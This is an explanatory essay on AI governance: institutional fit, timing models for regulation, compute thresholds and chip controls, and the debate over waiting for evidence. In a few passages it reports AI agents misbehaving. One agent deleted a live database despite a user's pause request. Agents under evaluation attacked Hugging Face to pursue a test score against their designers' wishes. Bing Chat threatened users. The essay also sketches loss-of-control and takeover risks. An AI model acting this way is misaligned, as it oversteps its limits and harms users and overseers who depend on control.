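# Can existing institutions manage AI risk, and is there still time to act?

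## The question and the tasks an institution must perform

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), inviting AI companies to show the US government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section gave officials no authority to require a licence or advance clearance, so a government that objected to a model would have to rely on powers it already held.

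That order is one small part of AI governance, the effort to steer how companies build and use AI. The institutions involved include laws, agencies, courts, company boards and treaties. Much of the current argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. People disagree about whether existing institutions or new ones should govern these models, and about when they should do it. Some doubt that anyone can still change the technology's course.

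The answer to each question limits the answer to the other. Suppose that dangerous models will arrive in four years and that a capable inspectorate takes three years to build. Lawmakers then have one year to start building it. If the models will arrive in two years, the inspectorate would come too late, and society would have to rely on the powers that courts, agencies and boards already have. And if only a new body could halt a dangerous project, lawmakers have less time to act than the forecasts suggest, because they must allow for the time it takes to build that body.

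### The risks, documented and forecast

Misuse is the best documented of the dangers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey by a largely Chinese group of companies and research institutes with some European academics, describes several cases. In one, recorded by the FBI since April 2025, attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials and try to obtain account access, sensitive information or money. The danger of cyberattack is also becoming better documented. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* lists that announcement among the reasons the White House changed its mind about oversight. The danger of biological attack, in which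 a model could guide an unskilled person through making a dangerous pathogen, is still a forecast.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators did not ask for and they fail to stop it. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2025 an agent (a model that acts through software tools) deleted a company's live database even though the user had asked it to pause changes. A year later, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites the attack as evidence that models will pursue a good test score even when doing so conflicts with their designers' wishes. The large-scale version, in which systems far beyond human ability overpower their makers, is a forecast, and forecasters disagree about whether it will happen within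 months, within years or not at all.

The risk of concentrated power is partly documented and partly extrapolated. Legal scholar Simon Chesterman, writing in Just Security while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, collected figures on where AI research happens. Academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. Around 70% of people finishing an AI doctorate went into industry, up from about 20% two decades before. These figures show that talent and knowledge have shifted into companies, but it is an extrapolation to say that a company, or a government with a company's help, might use such a lead to escape elections and courts.

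The World Internet Conference group, which left military uses out of its study, sorted the evidence in much the same way. It found that crime, false information and failures in critical systems already cause harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Police and courts can deal with a voice-cloning fraud after the event and get better at it with practice. For irreversible harms, the group recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds fixed in advance and a way to shut the system down. The dangers with the thinnest evidence therefore call for the earliest action, which explains much of the disagreement over timing.

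### Measuring the frontier

"At or near the highest level of capability" is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers have looked for something they can count. They usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's AI Act treats any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, puts the cost of a training run that size at tens of millions of euros.

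A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore crosses the EU threshold at about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations).

Compute is a useful measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But it is only a proxy. The World Internet Conference group defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold, arguing that specialised skills and access to tools can make a system risky whatever its size. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below its compute threshold, based on factors such as the number of users and the potential for large-scale harm.

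Developers also differ in how they release their models. Some keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or alter it, and nobody can recall such an open-weight model after its release.

The capability measure used most often in arguments about timing is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that estimates the model's chance of success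 from the human time, t. The estimated chance is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b log t)), where a and b come from the fit. The 50% horizon is the t at which a equals b log t.

This number measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people, not how long the model can work unsupervised. The human times come from people new to the task, more like a fresh contractor than an experienced employee. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks can differ widely. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. The same proportional increase in the horizon can also require very different amounts of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems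 and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the earlier growth look more impressive than it was, but it does little to account for growth at the longer horizons that models have reached since.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that time horizons have doubled about every four months, which works out to an eightfold increase each year. METR's tests have had trouble keeping up. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer tasks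 but still described capabilities as getting harder to measure. Models' judgment lags behind their coding ability. When models designed evaluations for METR staff, the staff found none of them useful.

### Existing law, new duties or new bodies

Chesterman starts from the premise that "most laws can govern most AI use cases most of the time." Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not a model wrote the email. People who rely on this point want governments to use existing authority, meaning powers that public bodies already hold and could apply to AI without new legislation.

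A more ambitious answer gives existing bodies new duties. A medical-device regulator, for instance, might enforce new rules for devices that contain AI. Chesterman thought this sector-by-sector approach was the most likely to gain traction, and pointed to new laws on autonomous vehicles, financial technology and medical devices.

The remaining answer is to create new bodies. Chesterman has proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The EU has set up an AI Office that can demand information, evaluate models and require corrections, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These answers can overlap, since the AI Office is a new body within a much older one, the European Commission.

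CeSIA's chapter, drawing on the political scientist Allan Dafoe, uses the idea of institutional fit, the degree to which an institution matches the scale, scope and character of the problem. Self-driving cars fit existing institutions fairly well because the people at risk are mostly road users, whom traffic-safety agencies already exist to protect. A frontier model can affect national security, jobs and elections at once, and no single agency is responsible for all three. CeSIA finds gaps in expertise, in coordination between agencies and levels of government, and in speed, since rule-making moves more slowly than AI development.

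Assessing how well an institution fits its tasks helps identify its weaknesses, but is less useful for choosing a remedy. An agency that lacks expertise can hire engineers, and CeSIA lists that remedy alongside new specialised regulators and partnerships with outside experts. Poor coordination among existing agencies is not obviously a reason to create another. If existing institutions are too slow, a new body could be designed for fast-moving technology, but waiting for a legislature to create it also takes time.

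### The six tasks

A more practical test is to ask what the institution has to do. CeSIA borrows a list of three jobs from Markus Anderljung and colleagues: developing safety standards, showing regulators what companies are doing, and making companies comply. A fuller list, with testing as a separate task, has six: seeing what developers are doing, setting standards, testing models, stopping dangerous activity, responding to incidents, and coordinating across borders. Regulators of aircraft and medicines perform versions of all six, so those industries are useful comparisons, although their products change far more slowly.

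Seeing comes first because the other tasks depend on it. In the United States, a drug company must generally file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new compound on people, so the agency learns of a trial before the first dose. By contrast, outside researchers get into AI companies largely by invitation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the work.

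Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Two weeks later, OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a human two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, but on a measure similar to METR's the company found only a small increase in the pace of progress, as Mother Jones reported. The two companies may differ, but nobody on the outside can check, and neither could a regulator with no right to the data.

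Setting standards means defining "safe" in terms an inspector can check. The maker of a large airliner must show that a full cabin can empty within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits. The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the riskiest models, but CeSIA points out that this leaves much open, including what counts as adequate and what evidence would prove it.

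Testing determines whether a particular product meets the standard. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, but FDA reviewers examine the data and often redo the analysis. For frontier models, the nearest equivalents are government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private groups such as METR. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to run a time-horizon evaluation, so a 30-day window leaves little time to repeat one that goes wrong, and none to develop a new test when the old one has stopped working.

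Of these tasks, people disagree most about stopping. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the type within days, and the US authority kept it grounded for twenty months. An AI company can likewise switch off a model that runs on its own servers, if it chooses to or if someone has the power to force it. No one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any power to stop one has to be used before the weights are published.

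When something goes wrong, someone has to find out why and tell everyone else. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board does this. It neither certifies aircraft nor writes the safety rules, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. AI has few comparable arrangements. The World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

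The same group found conspicuous gaps in how countries exchange information about risks and rehearse together for emergencies. Aviation has the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency through which 193 states agree on minimum safety standards and recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if they meet those standards. States could do this because they controlled their own airspace and licensed the airlines that used it. In AI, as Chesterman noted in Just Security, companies dominate, and international organisations are poorly designed to include them.

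## How delay changes the risk, and the case for waiting

An institution that can perform all six tasks still has to decide when to use its powers. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, argued that there is rarely a good time to intervene. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow," as he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

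More research cannot always make up for how little is known about a technology early on. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects appear only as people turn it into products and build it into economic and social life. A careful study of the first web browsers could not have measured what social media does to teenagers, because social media did not exist yet.

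Collingridge called the later problem entrenchment. He studied cases such as nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and found that mistakes were hardest to correct when a technology had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI fits this description only in part. Its data centres are enormous, expensive and specialised, but a developer can quickly replace a model that it keeps on its own servers.

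Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, and keeping alternatives available. He recognized that this is hard because competing firms and countries tend to race to develop one approach instead of exploring others, and because experts defend the technology they know. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them influence over more powerful interests.

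### How waiting can make control harder

Open-weight release is the simplest case. A law that takes effect in 2028 can stop a company from publishing a dangerous model in 2029, but it does nothing about copies that people downloaded in 2027. A year of delay does little harm if companies publish only harmless models during it, but if they publish even one dangerous model, the release can't be undone.

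Economic dependence builds more slowly, and most of the evidence for it comes from older technologies. Collingridge described a loop in energy planning. Planners expected demand to grow, so they built more power stations, and consumers then used more because supply was plentiful. The forecast came true partly because the planners had acted on it, and alternatives such as energy efficiency looked riskier than they were. Companies that build data centres for the demand they expect could start a similar loop. A regulator who later wanted to withdraw a model would have to consider the hospitals and banks that had reorganised their work around it.

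A growing industry also gains influence over the people who study it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for big technology companies or received funding or awards from them. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These figures don't measure influence over legislatures, but legislators who lack technical staff depend on outside experts, and the longer they wait, the fewer of those experts may be independent.

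Finally, AI may speed up its own development. In their AI governance essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) note that engineers at some frontier companies say current models write most of the code for the next ones. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also supports this possibility. If the whole industry kept up that pace, a two-year wait would allow as much progress as four years at the old rate. That assumption is doubtful, because METR's estimate was uncertain and OpenAI's own figures pointed to a smaller change.

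Institutions also tend to misjudge growth of this kind even when the figures are public. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that solar power's growth would level off or fall. The industry kept growing at about 25% a year, which multiplies output ninefold in ten years.

### A two-period model

A simple model can illustrate what the argument over timing depends on. Suppose a government can act now or wait for one period. The technology is dangerous with probability p, in which case it will cause harm H unless the government prevents it. Acting now costs c, whether or not the danger is real, and prevents the harm with probability s0. Waiting reveals whether the danger is real, so the government pays c only if it is, but acting then prevents the harm only with probability s.

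The expected loss from acting now is c + p(1 − s0)H. The expected loss from waiting is pc + p(1 − s)H. Acting now is therefore better when

c(1 − p) < p(s0 − s)H.

The left side is the expected cost of regulating something that turns out to be harmless, and the right side is the expected extra harm from acting late.

Now let p = 0.1, H = 1,000, c = 10 and s0 = 0.95. Acting now has an expected loss of 15, made up of 10 for the rule and 5 for the chance that it fails. If a late rule would work as well as an early one, waiting has an expected loss of 6, and the government should wait. The two options are equal when s = 0.86, and below that acting now is better. So a drop of only nine percentage points in the chance of success is enough to cancel the value of knowing whether the danger is real.

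The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the following table shows. Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Acting now is better when s is |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | below 0.86 |
| The rule costs five times as much (c = 50) | below 0.50 |
| The early rule is badly aimed (s0 = 0.6) | below 0.51 |
| The chance of danger is 1% (p = 0.01) | at no value |
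| The government notices a real danger in time only 80% of the time | at any value |
| Repeal recovers 80% of the cost if the technology is safe | below 0.93 |

The fifth row matters most for AI. The original model assumes that waiting always brings an answer. If the government recognises a real danger in time only with probability r, the condition for acting now becomes c(1 − pr) < p(s0 − rs)H. With r at 0.8, acting now is better even if a late rule would always work, because one time in five the government would not recognise a real danger in time to make one. If late action works as well as early action, acting now becomes better when r falls to about 0.9. Someone who wants to wait therefore needs a good reason to think the government will recognise the danger in time.

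Low repeal costs also favour acting early. If the government can recover a share k of the cost once it learns that the technology is safe, the left side of the original condition shrinks to c(1 − k)(1 − p). An early mistake then costs less, so even a small advantage from moving first is enough to justify acting early.

The fourth row is a problem for advocates of early action. At a 1% chance of danger, the government should wait even if late action would be useless, because the rule costs more than the expected harm it would prevent. Raising H to 10,000 would reverse that result. Nobody has measured either number for the worst AI risks, so the model can't settle the dispute, but it does show that the answer depends on those two numbers.

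### How fast to adopt a risky technology

A government can also control how widely people use a technology while they learn about it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast that use should spread. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. A disaster damages the sectors that have switched, and some of them cannot switch back.

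The argument depends mainly on three assumptions. First, the damage grows in proportion to the new technology's power. Second, adoption is sometimes irreversible. The economists suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm pupils. Third, people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology, and each year that passes without a disaster makes one less likely.

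In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. When it does, half the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it and suffer damage of one to five times their output. The estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40. The best course is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

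A better technology should spread more slowly because faster improvement also makes the damage grow faster in sectors that are stuck with it. And when most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future, a few years of delay give up only a small part of them.

The 60-year figure depends heavily on a growth rate close to the discount rate, which makes permanent damage look enormous. The economists discount the future at 4% a year, so the total cost of a loss that grows at 3.8% is 500 times its first-year value (1 ÷ 0.002). At 2.6% growth, it is only about 71 times. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that the result reverses when the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Faster improvement then justifies faster adoption, although adoption should still be gradual.

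Their result on private firms depends less on the exact numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt too early. It may also adopt in the wrong sectors, since a use that harms the public, such as disinformation on social media, can be profitable. A tax set for each sector could correct this, but it requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A rougher remedy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors for a fixed period and let firms choose freely in the others.

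The economist Joshua Gans challenged the assumption that delay gives people time to learn about AI's harms. If they can learn only by using AI, they learn nothing by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which wider use makes people more likely to discover a hidden harm. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 30% chance of also causing harm of 4. Using it in the first period produces an average loss of 0.2. But if full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and society can then withdraw it, there is a 70% chance of enjoying the benefit safely in the second period. Even after discounting that period by a tenth, the expected gain is 0.63, which outweighs the first-period loss.

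Gans's answer changes when society cannot withdraw the technology. A planner who expects AI to be beneficial should then be more cautious than if there were nothing to learn, while a pessimist may still want a limited trial. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, concludes that a pause is worthwhile only if people can learn about the harms during it.

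How people can learn about an AI risk depends on the risk. Nobody can discover in a laboratory how language models will change the job market. Testers can check before release whether a model finds security flaws in software, and they would rather not learn about the gravest misuse by experience. Gans mostly had in mind risks that can't be studied in a laboratory, including job losses and misinformation, and set existential risk aside. Laboratory testing is also not always contained, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

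Both models also concern how widely people use AI, so they don't cover an AI system that is dangerous inside the company that trains it, before any customers use it.

### The case for waiting

Most people who would wait still think AI is important. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put it in the same class as electricity and the internet. The two Princeton computer scientists reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that might suddenly become superintelligent. They offer "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

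The prediction rests on the difference between inventing something and putting it to use. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products that companies build with it, such as an AI code editor. Early adoption comes next, followed by adaptation, as people change how they live and work. Each stage takes time, and he stresses the large gap between a capable model and a useful product. Electricity followed this pattern. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades.

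If that is right, the late-action probability s stays high for years, because regulators will see harms while these are still small and can respond as they have with other technologies. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the same two writers also object to assigning p any value, because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted in Casper and colleagues).

Narayanan and Kapoor still advise governments to act. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises their advice as reducing uncertainty and building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures, taken in case superintelligent AI proves hard to control, will do damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

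Early rules could do damage by targeting the wrong danger. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Obsolete rules can be harmless, but the false assurance from a mistaken rule can do lasting harm, as happened with lead. One scientist dominated research on environmental lead in the 1930s, and his findings came to determine an incorrect limit for safe exposure. Both cases bear on the model's s0. An early rule for AI might have much less than a 95% chance of working, and it might be harder to repeal than lawmakers expect, since regulatory systems tend to persist.

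Rules also prevent some inventions. Gans cites research finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% when a change in US product-liability law seemed possible. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a device that was never invented. Winter and Bullock similarly blame excessive regulation of nuclear power for deaths from air pollution that reactors could have prevented. They add that restricting AI in democracies may do little for safety if authoritarian states continue developing it.

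Finally, rules can protect the companies they are meant to restrain from smaller competitors. Suppose compliance costs $10 million. A company that spends billions on data centres can easily pay that, while a start-up that has raised $20 million may have to close. The EU's compute threshold reduces this problem, because a small developer cannot afford a training run large enough to reach it. Requiring every developer to have a licence would bring the problem back.

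Critics have questioned the inference that AI is a normal technology because its adoption is slow. In *ai is not normal technology*, the LessWrong version of her post, the blogger calls this a non sequitur because effects that arrive gradually at first may still be unlike those of any earlier technology. She nevertheless thinks the policy conclusions may be correct, because countries that slowed down could fall behind their adversaries. "Slow" is also relative. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* remarks that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered a transformation over decades fast.

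A more serious problem is that some harms don't require widespread adoption. Hospitals take years to reorganise around a new tool, but one attacker can use a model the day it comes out. The attack on Hugging Face did not depend on how quickly businesses were adopting agents. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience for such cases. That may be the right remedy for software, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but it is harder to see how it would work quickly enough against a new pathogen. The case for waiting is also weaker for harms that have already arrived. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

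### Waiting for evidence

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 countries, called this problem the "evidence dilemma" in its January 2025 edition. Because AI can advance quickly, governments may have to weigh risks before they have much scientific evidence about them. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for conclusive evidence could leave governments unprepared for a sudden jump in capability. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the time between the first sign of a harm and the loss of control may be much shorter.

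Several influential people have favored waiting. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, arguing that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science." Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Also in 2024, a group of 17 authors proposed that policies that require a heavy commitment should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

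Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that the available evidence is skewed, partly because developers control much of it. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem, but Casper and colleagues complain that it never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily stop a model from insulting a group of people, but the model can still associate that group with worse qualities. Benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness often track a model's general capability instead.

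The risk of a rare disaster is easy to underestimate because a run of successes can look like proof of safety. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart during launch in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, since a craft with a 5% chance of failure on each flight would complete nine in a row 63% of the time.

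Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used calls for more evidence to stall. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." Opponents of action on fossil fuels later made much the same argument. The researchers found that five of the 17 authors who had called for evidence-based AI policy, including Meta's vice president for AI research, had industry ties that their article did not disclose.

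This is a good reason to ask who is calling for delay, but it does not show that they are wrong. The US Surgeon General had reported by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence, whereas much of the evidence on the worst AI risks does not exist yet. Some of those who favour waiting, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, have also long criticised the AI industry's claims. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who favours waiting as a single camp.

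Their positive proposal is that when evidence is scarce, the first job of regulation should be to produce it. Both sides can accept this more easily. They set out 15 goals for such policies and find that the United States, China, the EU, Britain and three other countries all have considerable room to do more. The 17 authors they criticise had also asked for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what part regulators should play. Reducing uncertainty is also one of Narayanan and Kapoor's aims.

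### Rules that can change with the evidence

Winter and Bullock base their whole strategy on this overlap. They would avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on giving governments information, expertise and flexible powers, partly because an agency takes years to staff. In the two-period model, these measures raise the chance of recognising a danger in time (r) and of dealing with it late (s), with little loss if AI proves harmless. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible.

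California and New York have started by requiring frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. These policies describe what a company intends to do, but regulators also need data about what its models can do. Companies are more reluctant to disclose that data, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest. A transparency law that let developers decide what data to disclose would do little to raise r.

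Legislators could go further and agree in advance on what evidence would bring stricter rules into force. One trigger might be a government test showing that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The developer would then have to keep the weights secure and delay release until the safeguards worked. Such a law could be acceptable to people who doubt the danger, because they expect the trigger never to be met, and it would give people who fear the danger a commitment that lobbyists could not easily delay later.

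It is hard to choose a measurement that will still work when it is needed. A law that imposed new duties at a time horizon of 40 hours would have been difficult to apply by May 2026, because METR's tests could not reliably measure horizons that long. The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for a response. If horizons keep doubling every four months and a duty takes a year to come into force, new models will by then have horizons eight times as long as that of the model that triggered the duty. Legislators would therefore have to set the trigger at one-eighth of the level they feared. There would be less evidence of danger at that level, and the argument about acting too soon would start again.

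An expiry date limits the harm from the opposite mistake, regulating something harmless. Acemoglu and Lensman's temporary ban for the most dangerous sectors, for example, ends once the technology has had time to prove reasonably safe. A legislature can also pass an early rule for three or five years, after which it lapses unless legislators vote to renew it.

Expiry dates in laws do not always work as intended. Congress let the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, but it made permanent most of the Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005. In both cases the outcome depended on which side was politically stronger when the date arrived. An AI rule passed in 2027 with a five-year limit would come up for renewal in 2032, when the industry would probably be richer and more of the economy would depend on it. If the rule had prevented a disaster by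 then, its supporters might have little evidence that it had done so.

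## Whether it is already too late

An AI law that comes up for renewal in 2032 matters only if governments can still influence the technology by then. Some people think it is already too late. Those who disagree usually argue that governments and companies still have some ways to control frontier AI, but that these are getting weaker and take time to use, so anyone who means to use them should start now. The political scientist Ian Bremmer put it bluntly in a 2023 article for GZERO Media, writing, "If governments don't get it right soon, it's possible they never will."

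The conclusion follows only if a government can use a means of control before that control stops working, just as a new inspectorate has to be ready before the dangerous models arrive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Amodei still wants new laws, but a fatalist could use the same comparison to argue that they will come too late.

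### What governments can still control

Some controls worked in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's suspension was short, and none of these models were open-weight. But officials imposed these controls before Congress had passed any law on frontier AI.

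The supply of chips gives governments a more lasting means of control. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A chip factory is much harder to hide than a training run. Amodei wants tighter limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three bills in Congress that Amodei supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

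Most of those chips end up in a few very large data centres, which inspectors could find and visit. A developer could spread its training across many smaller sites, but it would lose efficiency because the chips would have to exchange data over longer distances. There are also few companies to regulate. A count based on LinkedIn profiles put the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams at about 26,000 in July 2026. A regulator could know all of these companies well, but not the millions of businesses that use their models.

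Open-weight models are the weak point in any attempt to restrict dangerous AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models. If a government keeps a dangerous closed model off the market, it may therefore have only about four months before anyone can download a similar one. That might be long enough to fix the worst software flaws, but not to prepare hospitals for a new pathogen. The lag depends partly on what companies choose to publish, so a government able to restrict the release of weights could lengthen it.

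*Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against building superintelligence, concludes in its chapter *Engineering the future* that human institutions can probably manage AI tools about as powerful as today's, given enough will and coordination. It also calls for strong limits on which models companies may publish, because users can remove the safeguards from open models.

### How fast a compute threshold wears out

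Compute thresholds are getting weaker because developers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 ÷ g^t FLOP after t years. The requirement will fall to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 1 ÷ log10(g) years.

The most familiar estimate of g is about three. Epoch's 2024 study of language models found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months, or an annual improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2025 that the rate might be 60 times a year for models that catch up with an earlier frontier. The table also includes two rates in between.

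| Efficiency gain per year | Time for 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Suppose legislators set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to cover models that could help a novice make a pathogen, and the law takes two years to come into force. Even at the slowest rate of efficiency improvement, a developer could by then build such a model with about a ninth of the compute, and the law would not apply to it. Legislators could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more small developers. The threshold would still cover the newest and largest models, because the leading companies keep spending more on training.

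Limits on compute could also slow progress at the frontier. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 each year and efficiency triples, both in line with Epoch's estimates, effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5. If an agreement froze the size of training runs, only the efficiency gains would remain, and the same progress would take 2.4 times as long (log 13.5 ÷ log 3). A danger five years away without the freeze would be about 12 years away with it, or about nine if efficiency improved sixfold each year. The real delay could be longer, since researchers need compute to discover better methods, or shorter if AI speeds up their work.

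Some kinds of intervention have also become more useful over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about such dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and they can help with the research. A year of delay may therefore be worth more now than it was in 2023, though it is harder to obtain.

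### The case for fatalism

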